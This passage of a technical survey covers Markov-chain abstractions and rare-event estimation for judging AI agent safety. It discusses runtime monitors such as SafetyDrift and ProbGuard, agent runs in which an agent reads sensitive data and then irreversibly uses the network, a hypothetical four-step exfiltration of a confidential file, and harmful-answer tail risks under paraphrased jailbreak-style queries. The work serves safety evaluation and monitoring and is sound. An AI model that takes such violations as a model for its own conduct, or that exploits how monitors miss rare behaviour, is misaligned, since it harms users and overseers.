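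Testing more orders helps only if the penalty doesn't rule out models with longer memory. *hdMTD* (2025), which presents a software package for long-memory models, compares orders one to six on an example dataset using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). BIC replaces the 2 in Akaike's penalty with the logarithm of the number of observations. Order two had the best BIC, although a separate method had identified the state six steps back as potentially relevant. A full order-six model has so many probabilities to estimate that the better fit from including one distant state rarely outweighs the penalty.

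The Chapman–Kolmogorov test takes a different approach. In a one-step chain with transition table $T$, the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in two steps are given by $T^2$. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) compares this prediction with the two-step frequencies $\hat T^{(2)}$ observed in sequences of internal states from reasoning models:

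$$\text{CK}=\frac{\|T^2-\hat T^{(2)}\|_F}{\|\hat T^{(2)}\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The errors were mostly smaller than in shuffled sequences. Shuffling removes the dependence between steps, so the shuffled sequences also satisfy the relation apart from sampling noise and indicate how large an error noise can produce. In the three-step example, this test would find nothing at two steps. At three steps, the chain would predict a 50% chance of returning to the same state, while the data would show 90%.

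Lopez-Miguel and colleagues try to avoid the problem by learning states that contain the relevant history. Their algorithm, like the one Dong and colleagues used, can assign two occurrences of the same observation to different states if different futures follow. They contrast this with TraceToChain and ProbGuard, which define the states before counting transitions. However, the algorithm needs enough examples of each history to detect a difference, and 20 runs per chain may not provide them.

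### A rejected chain can still be useful

With enough data, a statistical test will reject almost any simplified model, so the size of the error matters as well as its significance. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) fitted chains of orders one to four to labels that mark each token of a text as hallucinated or not. Every increase in order was statistically significant, but none raised the log-likelihood by more than 0.35%. This supports a first-order chain for typical text. It is weaker evidence about how hallucinations begin, because only 0.4% of steps from a normal token lead to a hallucinated one, so they have little effect on an average over all tokens.

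Memory was more substantial in the agent traces that Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, collected from Claude Sonnet in a simulated environment. They sorted the steps of 357 runs into five levels of risk, from safe to violated. A run counts as violated if, for example, the agent has read sensitive data and then irreversibly used the network. They compared three lengths of memory:

| Steps remembered | Next-state accuracy | Log-likelihood |
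|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.3% | −0.631 |
| 2 | 81.6% | −0.546 |
| 3 | 83.6% | −0.494 |

A chi-squared test rejected the one-step chain ($p<0.001$), and TraceToChain would probably have rejected it too. If the log-likelihoods are averages over the 2,375 training transitions, conditioning on the previous two states instead of one raises the total log-likelihood by about 202 and, with five states, adds at most 80 parameters.

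Dhodapkar and Pishori nevertheless kept the one-step chain for their monitor, which warns when a violation is likely within the next few steps. On 72 test runs, the one-step and two-step versions both caught 36 of 38 violating runs (94.7%) and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe ones (11.8%). With so few runs, the test could easily have missed a modest difference between the two versions.

Some of the memory probably came from combining different tasks. In the chain for all tasks, an agent had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps from the "mild" level, but only a 29.5% chance from the more serious "critical" level. Mild states were more common in communication tasks, all of which ended in violations, while critical states occurred across all kinds of task. Within each kind, higher levels carried more risk. Earlier steps can therefore help predict the next one just because they reveal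 which kind of task the agent is doing. The monitor uses a separate chain for each kind, as TraceToChain recommends for a corpus that fails its tests.

Cho and colleagues use a control that detects a different problem, a model so permissive that it accepts actions in any order. On the datasets they tested, their automata rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled real sequences. This shows that the automata constrain which action can follow which, but it does not test for longer memory.

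### A failure probability without any failures

TraceToChain adds one to every count, including the counts for success and failure. With $m$ working states, $c_i$ departures from state $i$ and $c_{ij}$ moves from $i$ to $j$, the estimated probability is

$$\hat P_{ij}=\frac{c_{ij}+1}{c_i+m+2}.$$

If there are six working states and the agent leaves one of them 100 times without failing, the estimated probability of failure from that state is $1/108$, or about 0.9%. This figure comes from the added one, as it did for the unsafe state U in the earlier three-state example.

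Small probabilities like this accumulate over a run. Suppose each of the six states has 100 departures, ten to success and none to failure. The data then contain 60 runs, all successful. In every state, the chain gives success a probability of 11/108 and failure 1/108, so it predicts that one run in 12 will fail. The KS test would not reject the chain, because the predicted times to success are only slightly too short. The gap is about 0.04, and with 60 successes the test allows a gap of about 0.17.

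*Measuring the Unmeasurable* reports two kinds of 95% interval around such estimates. A credible interval comes from Bayesian statistics. It starts from the assumption that all sets of probabilities for a state's exits are equally likely, then updates this assumption with the observed counts. The resulting distribution for one probability is

$$P_{ij}\sim\text{Beta}(c_{ij}+1,\;c_i-c_{ij}+m+1),$$

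and the interval leaves out 2.5% at each end. For the failure probability of 1/108, it runs from about 0.02% to 3.4%. This is a more useful summary than the single figure, but it can never include zero, even if failure from that state is impossible.

A bootstrap interval measures how much the estimate would vary with a different sample of runs. TraceToChain resamples whole runs with replacement, which preserves the dependence between steps in a run, and recalculates the probabilities many times. But if a particular failure never occurs in the data, its count is zero in every resample, and its estimated probability changes only with the number of departures. If that number varied between 80 and 120, the bootstrap interval would run from about 0.8% to 1.1%, which would look very precise because the data contain no examples of the failure.

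Credible and bootstrap intervals for the probabilities of moving between working states had similar widths in most cases. The median width for each framework was between 0.108 and 0.116 for credible intervals and between 0.084 and 0.103 for bootstrap intervals. The widest exceeded 0.3. By default, the bootstrap keeps the original clusters, so it omits the uncertainty from grouping the steps. Repeating the clustering for each resample gave wider intervals.

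Transition probabilities out of rarely visited states are the least certain. In ReAct, a common agent design that alternates reasoning with actions, the estimated probability of success from a "wait" state is 0.057, with a credible interval of 0.007 to 0.153. These figures are consistent with one success in 27 departures, a raw frequency of 0.037, so smoothing raised the estimate by about half.

The intervals are also hard to connect to the overall success rates in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*. In every state listed for ReAct, at least 28% of the probability of ending the run goes to success, so the chain must predict that at least 28% of runs eventually succeed, but another table reports an overall success rate of 5.8%. The two figures evidently come from different chains with the same label, since the first chain has six states and the second has nine.

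Dhodapkar and Pishori use Wilson intervals, which do not require smoothing. They estimate the probability of moving from "mild" directly to "violated" at 0.13, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.16. They give no interval for moves that never occurred, such as from "safe" directly to "violated". The widths of the other intervals suggest about 600 departures from "safe". With that many departures, the upper Wilson limit for an unobserved move would be about 0.006.

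### How TriCEGAR and ProbGuard check their models

Two other systems that learn Markov models from agent traces do not test the one-step assumption:

| System | Unobserved transitions | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| TraceToChain | One added to every count | AIC and KS tests |
| TriCEGAR | Probability zero | Comparison of predicted paths with the log |
| ProbGuard | One added to each permitted transition, or zero for driving | Bound on the number of samples needed |

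*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) builds abstract states with a decision tree. Each branch tests a variable that the agent's software records, such as whether the agent has written any files. The tests used are those that best predict the next tool. The resulting model has separate transition probabilities for each tool. A model checker, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in such a model, then finds the highest possible probability of success and the lowest possible probability of failure.

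If the model checker finds a path that violates a requirement, TriCEGAR is designed to compare that path with the recorded traces. Suppose one run moved from A to B and another from B to an unsafe state U. The model then allows the path A, B, U, even if no run followed it. TriCEGAR would split B on the grounds that it combines different situations. That may be correct, but the path could also be real behaviour missing from the log. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no guarantee about unobserved runs, and the probabilistic version of this refinement is still under development.

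Their prototype also calculates how probable each run is under the model. For the first $k$ steps, with states $s_i$ and tools $a_i$, the score is

$$\ell_k=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\log P(s_i,a_i,s_{i+1}).$$

The monitor issues a warning if the score is far below the average for earlier runs at the same step. In a test with 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 altered traces of file operations, it detected runs of unusual length and runs with unusual proportions of reading and writing. It also produced many false alarms about the proportions. Koohestani and colleagues attribute these false alarms to abstract states that combine too many patterns.

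The false alarms are evidence of poor fit, but the score is not a goodness-of-fit test. A single transition missing from the model has probability zero, which makes the score minus infinity. The average score for earlier runs is finite only if the model already contains all their transitions. Koohestani and colleagues list validation on held-out traces among the measures still needed.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) defines abstract states by yes-or-no conditions that an expert chooses, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. The expert also rules out impossible transitions, and smoothing adds one to the count of every other transition. Impossible transitions therefore get no probability, but the estimate for a possible transition that was never observed still comes from the added one.

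ProbGuard gives a bound on the number of samples needed for accurate estimates instead of a fit test. The bound assumes that the states form a Markov chain, and Wang, Poskitt and colleagues state that it does not cover errors from a poor choice of states. They used 30 traces for each chain, although their calculations required at least 185 for driving and 530 for household tasks.

They evaluated the monitor by its warnings instead. In household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, stopping the agent whenever its predicted chance of staying safe fell below 90% reduced unsafe outcomes from 40.6% to 2.6% and completed tasks from 59.4% to 10.4%. Stopping an agent early prevents many accidents even if the predicted probabilities are wrong, so these results are weak evidence of how well the chain fits.

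The false alarms in driving tests of Apollo, a system that does not rely on a language model, are more informative. A threshold of 30% produced no false alarms on safe runs, but a threshold of 50% flagged 75% of them. If the predictions were accurate, at least half of all flagged runs should end in a violation. For every 100 safe runs, 75 of which were flagged, there would then have to be at least 75 violating runs, or about 43% of all runs in those scenarios. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues do not report the actual share of violating runs. Comparing predicted risks with observed violation rates would test the chain on failures, which TraceToChain's time-to-success test leaves out.

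## What a high average score implies about rare trajectories

Label agreement, total variation distance and KL divergence each limit how wrong an abstraction can be about a particular event. These limits are useful for frequent events, but for rare ones they are usually so loose that an abstraction can score nearly perfectly and still miss the event completely.

### Agreement within a rare class of inputs

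Suppose an abstraction and a network disagree on a share $e$ of all inputs, and a class of inputs $E$ makes up a share $p$. The inputs that belong to $E$ and also cause a disagreement make up at most $e$ of the total, and at most $p$. The rate of disagreement within the class is therefore

$$P(\text{disagree}\mid E)=\frac{P(\text{disagree and }E)}{p}\le\min\left(1,\frac{e}{p}\right).$$

If an abstraction agrees with the network on 99% of inputs, the two disagree on at most 2% of a class that makes up half of the inputs, but they could disagree on up to 20% of a class that makes up 5%. If the class makes up 1% or less, they could disagree on all of it. Similarly, an abstraction that predicts the next state correctly at 99% of steps could be wrong at every step from a state where the network spends 1% of its time.

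Real abstractions often do better than this worst case. For the IMDB LSTM of Dong and colleagues, the overall score was consistent with disagreement on 30% of the network's mistakes, but the separate counts show disagreement on 9.6%.

### Total variation distance over a whole run

If the total variation distance between the network and the abstraction is $d$, the probabilities $p$ and $q$ that they assign to any event satisfy $|p-q|\le d$. This limits the absolute error but not the relative error. With $d=0.01$, an event with probability 0.3 under the network must have probability between 0.29 and 0.31 under the abstraction. For an event with probability 0.0001 under the network, the abstraction could assign any probability from 0 to 0.0101, which is 101 times the network's value.

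The distance has to cover whole runs, and errors at each step add up. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, consider two models that can match each other's moves at every step, except for a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. They prove that the total variation distance between traces of $n$ moves is then at most

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\le n\varepsilon,$$

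and that some pairs of models reach this limit. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the limit is 9.5% after 100 steps. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, it is 63%, which is close to no guarantee. The condition must also hold in every state, so an average error per step is not enough to apply the theorem.

Errors build up in this way in language models. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that models with good one-step predictions generated text that became less predictable as it went on, while human text stays about equally predictable throughout. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found the same drift in newer models, and on two of its datasets larger models drifted about as fast as smaller ones. Both papers compare a model with human language, but the same problem arises when an abstraction generates its own traces.

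### KL divergence and a very unlikely event

Let $k$ be the KL divergence from the network to the abstraction over whole runs. If we sort all runs into two groups, those in which the event occurs and those in which it does not, the divergence between the grouped distributions is at most $k$:

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\le k.$$

The second term is never below $-p$, because $(1-p)\ln(1-p)\ge -p$ and $-\ln(1-q)\ge 0$. Hence $p\ln(p/q)\le k+p$, and

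$$q\ge p\,\exp\left(-\left(\frac{k}{p}+1\right)\right).$$

For $k=0.01$ and $p=0.0001$, the exponent is −101, and $q$ can be as low as about $1.4\times10^{-48}$. An abstraction comes very close to this limit if it gives the event this probability and keeps the network's relative probabilities for everything else. In practice, such an abstraction treats the event as impossible. The same inequality allows $q$ to be as high as 0.0105, or 105 times the true value.

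A divergence of 0.01 nats over a 100-step run, or 0.0001 nats per step, would be an excellent score (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). For comparison, the automaton that Suresh, Roark and colleagues fitted to a recurrent network on broadcast news was worse than the network at predicting real text by 0.84 nats per word. But to guarantee that $q$ is at most 10% below $p=0.0001$, the divergence over the whole run would have to be about $5\times10^{-7}$ nats.

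Large errors on rare sequences also occur in practice. Training a language model on text amounts to minimizing the KL divergence from the language to the model. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found that LSTMs and transformers trained this way gave too little probability to sequences from the target language, especially rare ones, and too much to rare ill-formed sequences.

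### The three-state example over 100 steps

In the example with states A (common), B (less common) and U (unsafe), the network moves from B to U with probability 0.001, and the chain estimated from counts never does. Suppose each run starts in A and lasts 100 steps, and the network leaves A exactly as the chain does, so it never goes directly from A to U. The network spends about $0.1/(0.1+0.95)$, or 9.5%, of its steps in B. A run therefore contains about 9.4 departures from B, slightly fewer than 9.5 because it starts in A. The probability of reaching U is

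$$1-0.999^{9.4}\approx 0.0094.$$

The network reaches U in about 0.9% of runs. The chain predicts that no run will, which is correct for the other 99.1%.

We can also calculate the total variation distance between the network's runs and the chain's. From B, the chain stays in B with probability 0.05, and the network does so with probability 0.049. We can pair the two models' runs so that they make the same moves until the network goes to U, at which point the chain stays in B. The paired runs differ only if the network reaches U, which the chain never does, so the distance equals the probability that the network reaches U, 0.94%. Bian and Abate show that such a distance also measures how easily an observer can tell two models apart. Here, the best possible strategy for guessing from a single run whether it came from the network or the chain would be right 50.5% of the time.

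As described earlier, adding one to each count makes the KL divergence finite but the move from B to U nearly ten times too likely. With the new counts of 96, 6 and 1, the divergence per visit to B is

$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.9320}+0.049\ln\frac{0.049}{0.0583}+0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.0097}\approx 0.0181-0.0085-0.0023\approx 0.007.$$

Adding one also gives the chain a direct move from A to U, with probability 1/1003. This is a tiny probability, but a run leaves A about 90 times, so it contributes about as much to the risk as the move from B. The results for 100-step runs are:

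| Model | Probability of moving from B to U | Runs that reach U | KL divergence per step, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.001 | 0.94% | 0 |
| Chain from raw counts | 0 | 0% | infinite |
| One added to the counts for B only | 0.0097 | 8.8% | 0.0007 |
| One added to every count | 0.0097 | 17% | 0.0016 |

The fully smoothed chain overestimates the risk by a factor of about 18, yet its average score is worse by less than 0.002 nats per step. All three chains have the same next-state agreement, about 90%, because each always predicts a move to A.

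### What a clean set of runs establishes

An analyst can also ignore the abstraction and count failures directly. If an event has probability $p$ per run, $n$ independent runs all avoid it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound after a clean result:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A hundred clean runs leave an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million.

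*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same rule to tests in which people or programs try to make a model produce harmful output. If a model produces no harmful output on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, the upper bound on its harm rate is about 0.57%. Kaur also calculates that this result is 0.77 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%, so it should barely change someone's belief about which of the two rates is correct.

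The rule requires independent trials, so $n$ should count runs rather than steps. The 1,100 training steps in the three-state example are equivalent to 11 runs of 100 steps. If none of the 11 runs reaches U, the upper bound on the probability of reaching U in a run is 24%, although the chain built from them gives that probability as zero. Counting transitions separately doesn't tighten the bound. After 100 departures from B without a move to U, the upper bound on the probability of that move is about 3% per departure. With 9.4 departures per run, that still allows U in about a quarter of runs. Lowering the upper bound to the network's true rate of 0.94% would take 318 runs without U.

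The rule also shows how inefficient a random test set is for measuring agreement on rare inputs. To guarantee at least 90% agreement within a class that makes up 0.0001 of inputs, the overall disagreement rate must be at most 0.00001. Establishing that rate takes about 300,000 random inputs with no disagreements, of which about 30 belong to the class. If the analyst could obtain 30 inputs from the class directly, also with no disagreements, they would give the same guarantee.

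### Guarantees for a learned Markov chain

Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020), in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*, calculate how much data an analyst needs before the probabilities from a learned chain are reliable. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". If $\gamma$ is the true probability of some property and $\hat\gamma$ is the learned chain's probability, the guarantee is

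$$P(|\gamma-\hat\gamma|>\varepsilon)\le\delta.$$

The less demanding of their two guarantees covers a single property, the probability that the system reaches a failure state before it returns to its starting state. The other covers every property in CTL at once, a logic for statements such as "the agent never reaches an unsafe state" or "after any error, the agent eventually recovers". They also prove that no finite amount of data is enough to cover all of LTL, another common logic, because its formulas can magnify an error in a single transition.

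For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, their algorithms observed the following average numbers of events:

| System | Events for the failure probability | Events for all CTL properties |
|---|---|---|
| First system with 3 states | 191 | 1,463 |
| Second system with 3 states | 991 | 4,159 |
| 30 states | 2,753 | 8,404 |
| 64 states, some very rare | 1,386 | 1,872,863 |
| 200 states | 18,335 | 79,823 |

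The 64-state system has nine components that can fail and be repaired, and it counts as failed when all nine are down. The algorithm can establish that this failed state has a probability below 0.1 without visiting it. But CTL also includes properties of the form "if all nine components are down, then…". To estimate those, the algorithm has to visit the state many times, which explains the 1.9 million events.

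The first guarantee is cheap because an error of 0.1 is very large for a rare failure. The algorithm may stop once the number of traces $n$ satisfies

$$n\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\left[\frac14-\left(\left|\frac12-\hat\gamma\right|-\frac23\varepsilon\right)^2\right].$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, sampling stops after 46 traces if there are no failures. Estimating a failure probability of 0.0001 to within a tenth of its value requires $\varepsilon=0.00001$, for which the formula gives about 7.9 million traces.

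For this property, the chain also gives no better answer than counting the failed traces. Bazille and colleagues prove that if each trace runs from the starting state until it either returns there or fails, the chain's failure probability equals the share of traces that failed. This is because every departure in the data has a matching arrival, so the estimated flows through the chain reproduce the observed totals. A chain built by plain counting from traces without failures therefore always gives a failure probability of zero.

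The guarantee for all CTL properties has to account for small errors in transition probabilities whose effect grows over a run. In one of their examples, a system stays in its state with probability $1-2\tau$ and moves to each of two final states with probability $\tau$. It reaches the first final state half the time. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.001 and the learned chain gives the two moves probabilities of 0.0005 and 0.0015. No transition probability is off by more than 0.0005, but the chain reaches the first final state only 25% of the time.

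The number of visits required to each state grows with the square of this amplification. In the driving scenarios of Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, where the car often stays in the same abstract state for a long time, the amplification factor was between $10^7$ and $10^8$. This multiplies the required visits by at least $10^{14}$, so for driving they relied on a guarantee for a single property instead.

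The CTL guarantee also assumes that the analyst knows which transitions are possible. Bazille and colleagues add a small amount to the count of each possible transition, and choose the amount so that the smoothing error is at most a tenth of the sampling error. For B in the three-state example, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, they would add 0.117 instead of 1. The estimated probability of moving to U would then be 0.0012, close to the true 0.001. This is a coincidence, because the estimate for an unseen transition depends on the accuracy that the analyst requests, not on how often the network makes that transition. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the estimate would be 0.00012.

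Both guarantees assume that the data come from a Markov chain on the observed states. The proofs compare the learned transition table with a true one, which exists only if the next state depends on the current state alone. If an abstract state combines hidden states with different futures, the counts converge to an average over them. More data makes the estimate of that average more precise but does not remove the error in the chain's predictions about whole runs.

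Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019) prove in *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains* that any algorithm learning a whole chain from one long sequence needs more data when the chain spends a smaller share of its time in its rarest state.

### Testing a language model against an automaton

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* proposes a test that compares whole texts, so it does not require the language model to be a Markov chain. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues start with a known weighted automaton and draw texts from the model. They measure the difference between the two distributions by $\ell_1$ distance, which is twice the total variation distance. According to their theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the test accepts the automaton if the distance is below $\varepsilon$ and rejects it if the distance is above $\varepsilon$.

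The test first chooses a length $\theta$ such that the automaton gives less than $\varepsilon/3$ of its probability to longer texts. It rejects if more than $\varepsilon/3$ of the model's texts are longer than this. Otherwise it applies an existing test for distributions over a finite list of outcomes, taken from Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*. If $m$ is the number of possible texts up to length $\theta$, the number of samples is

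$$N=\Theta\left(\frac{\sqrt m}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{m}{\log m}\log\frac1\delta\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means that the formula leaves out a constant factor.

Agarwal and colleagues do not evaluate the formula for a particular vocabulary. With a realistic vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of up to ten tokens, $m$ is about $10^{47}$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula then gives about $3\times10^{45}$ samples, ignoring the constant. Even for texts of at most two tokens, it gives about 350 million. If an automaton stops with probability 0.01 after each token, $\theta$ must be about 340 tokens, and the number of samples has nearly 1,600 digits. (The printed formula for $\theta$ gives one token here, apparently because it uses a rate where it should use one minus that rate.) The test is more practical for traces of abstract states, where the formula gives roughly 50,000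 traces for three states and ten steps.

The true requirement is even higher. Canonne and colleagues prove that when the two thresholds differ by a constant factor, such as $\varepsilon/3$ and $\varepsilon$, the $m/\log m$ term must also grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The formula omits this dependence on $\varepsilon$.

The theorem also cannot hold as stated, because the thresholds for acceptance and rejection coincide. Suppose one model's distance from the automaton is just below $\varepsilon$ and another's is just above $\varepsilon$. If the two models are close enough to each other, $N$ texts from one are almost indistinguishable from $N$ texts from the other, so no test can reliably accept the first model and reject the second. Canonne and colleagues define the problem with a gap between the thresholds for this reason.

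The proof sketch does not close this gap. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 and the total distance is 0.25, all of it from short texts, so the test should accept. The sketch's argument is that short texts must contribute less than 0.1 because long texts contribute at most 0.2. But an upper limit on one part of a sum doesn't limit the other, and here the short texts contribute 0.25. The finite test is guaranteed to accept only up to 0.1 and to reject only from 0.3, so it could give either answer. The argument for rejection also fails, because it shows only that short texts contribute more than 0.1, which isn't enough to guarantee rejection.

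The sketch supports a weaker result. The test reliably rejects if the total distance is above about $5\varepsilon/3$. It reliably accepts if short texts contribute at most $\varepsilon/3$ to that distance and the model's share of long texts is clearly below $\varepsilon/3$.

A corrected test would still provide little information about rare events. An $\ell_1$ distance of $\varepsilon=0.1$ allows an error of 0.05 in the probability of any event. To estimate an event of probability 0.0001 to within half its value, $\varepsilon$ would have to be 0.0001, which takes a million times as many samples. The test's exponential scaling is also why Agarwal and colleagues have not run it on real transformers.

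### Events for which average fidelity is informative

Average scores are useful for frequent events. If the total variation distance over whole runs is 0.01 and an event occurs in half of the runs, the abstraction's estimate of the event's probability is within 2% of the true value. More than half of Dhodapkar and Pishori's test runs ended in a violation, so even a fairly rough chain could be useful for their monitor.

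A chain can also give good estimates for a rare sequence of common steps. Suppose an agent can read a confidential file, compress it, open a network connection and upload the result, and each of these four moves has probability 0.1 in the state where it becomes possible. If the agent is a Markov chain on these states, the probability of all four moves in a row is $0.1^4$, or 0.0001. Each state also occurs in many harmless runs, so the log might contain 1,000 departures from each. Every estimated probability then has a relative standard error of

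$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9}{0.1\times1000}}\approx 9.5\%,$$

and their product has one of about 19%. An analyst who counted complete sequences would need about 28 of them for the same precision, which would take about 280,000 departures from the first state. The chain is more efficient because it combines data from runs in which the full sequence never occurred.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) turns this idea into a guarantee for dangerous tasks that require several steps. In one example, evaluators test an agent ten times on each of four steps, starting from prepared states, and it fails every time. If the success probability is the same for every step, these 40 failures limit it to about 8.8% at 97.5% confidence. The probability of four successes in a row is then at most 0.00006. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, such a series could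 end at 166 points in a campaign of 169 attempts at individual steps, so the agent completes the task with probability at most 1%. Testing the whole sequence directly would take about 61,000 runs, all failures, to establish the same limit of 0.00006. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, however, the 40 tests support the 1% limit for only 10 attempts.

This guarantee requires that each step's success probability stay below its limit after every possible history, not just on average. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hidden variable that is fixed for a whole campaign. With probability $r$, every attempt succeeds, and otherwise every attempt fails. Tests of two steps would each show a success rate of $r$. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of $r^2$ for both steps succeeding, but the true probability is $r$. For $r=0.01$, the estimate is 100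 times too low.

A much rarer hidden variable can also have a large effect. Suppose that in one run in 1,000, the agent in the file example makes all four moves whenever it can, and otherwise behaves like the chain. The full sequence then has a probability of 0.0011, eleven times the chain's estimate, but the average frequency of each move rises only from 0.1 to 0.1009. With 1,000 departures from each state, the standard error of that frequency is about 0.0095, ten times the change, so the change would be too small to detect from the counts.

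## Measuring rare outputs directly, with an abstraction as a guide

A chain's estimate for a rare event can be wrong by a factor of ten without any sign in the counts. An analyst can avoid relying on it by measuring the event on the network, but this is expensive. If the event has probability $\mu$ and the analyst draws $n$ independent runs, the share of runs with the event has a relative standard error of

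$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{n\mu}}.$$

Estimating $\mu=0.0001$ with an error of 10% therefore takes about a million runs, enough for the event to occur about 100 times. At $\mu=10^{-9}$, the same error takes about $10^{11}$ runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured time of 0.0046 seconds per ten-token text for GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters. At that speed, $10^{11}$ texts would keep one graphics processor busy for about 15 years.

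Recent work on methods that need less compute mostly builds on two studies. In one of them, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) gave random inputs to three small transformers and estimated how often a particular token would be the most probable next token. They chose tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, computed reference values from 4.3 billion samples, and limited each method to 65,536 model runs. Methods that searched for inputs producing the token did best, followed by methods that extrapolated from the model's internal values. Both did better than plain sampling.

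Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted the risk of a large deployment from a small test set in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Many queries that usually get a harmless answer have a small probability of getting a harmful one. They fitted a curve to the ten highest of these probabilities and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method needs a probability for each test query. Estimating these by sampling took a lot of compute, so they mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful answer instead.

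### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outputs from a different model, in which the event is more common, and corrects for the difference. Let $p(y)$ be the network's probability of output $y$, let $q(y)$ be the other model's, and let $\Phi(y)$ be 1 if the event occurs in $y$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mu=\sum_y p(y)\Phi(y)=\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,\Phi(y).$$

The analyst samples from $q$, gives each output that contains the event a weight of $p(y)/q(y)$ and every other output a weight of zero, and averages the weights. This estimate is unbiased if $q$ gives positive probability to every output that contains the event and that the network can produce.

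In the earlier three-state example, the network moves from B to the unsafe state U with probability 0.001. Measuring this to within 10% by plain sampling takes about 100,000 departures from B. If the analyst samples from a model that moves to U half the time, each such move has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and 100 departures are enough.

Whole texts are harder because the weight is a product of ratios, one per token. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 100 tokens gives a weight of 131, and a ratio of 0.95 gives 0.006. Yang and colleagues split the relative variance of the estimate into two parts:

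$$\frac{\text{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mu^2}=\frac1n\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

Here $r$ is the share of samples in which the event occurs, and $\chi^2$ measures how much $q$ distorts the relative probabilities of the outputs that contain it. A good sampling model therefore makes the event common while distorting those relative probabilities as little as possible.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 313 harmful queries and five chat models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully when it always chose its most probable next token, but with 10,000 random answers per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries. To estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each query, they sampled from a modified version of the model that gives harmful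 answers more often, then reweighted the results. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 0.0001.

The evidence is weaker at the lowest probabilities because the reference values came from 10,000 plain samples. An event with probability 0.0001 occurs on average once in 10,000 samples and has a 37% chance of not occurring at all. Angell and colleagues left out queries whose reference value was zero, so the selection of the rarest cases depended partly on whether plain sampling happened to produce a harmful answer.

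They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could greatly change the estimated probability. For one query to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful of 25 paraphrases. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from others.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting does not need a second model. The analyst chooses a series of levels between the start of a run and the event, so that a run has to pass all of them to reach the event. If $L_k$ means passing level $k$ and $L_K$ is the event itself, then

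$$\mu=P(L_1)\,P(L_2\mid L_1)\cdots P(L_K\mid L_{K-1}).$$

The analyst starts many runs, keeps those that pass the first level, copies them and continues each copy separately. The copies diverge because the network's outputs are sampled at random. To estimate $\mu$, the analyst repeats this at every level and multiplies together the fractions of runs that pass.

If 10% of runs pass each of four levels, the product is 0.0001. If the levels were independent, the relative variance would be about $4\times 9/n$ with $n$ runs per level. A relative error of 10% would then take 3,600 runs per level, or 14,400 in total, instead of the million needed with plain sampling. Real errors are larger because copied runs share the same beginning.

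The levels require a way to rank unfinished runs. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025), which concerns formal models of systems with timers, ranks states by a function that should be higher where the event is more likely.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used splitting on the transformers and inputs from Wu and Hilton's study, again for probabilities from $10^{-5}$ down to $10^{-9}$. Their levels measure how far the target token's score is below the highest token score. They applied the method to internal vectors drawn from a distribution fitted to the real ones, not to actual inputs. The method therefore estimates the probability under the fitted distribution, and the estimate can't be trusted if that distribution fits extreme vectors poorly. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, mainly for inputs of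 hexadecimal characters, to this poor fit.

### Scoring underestimates and overestimates

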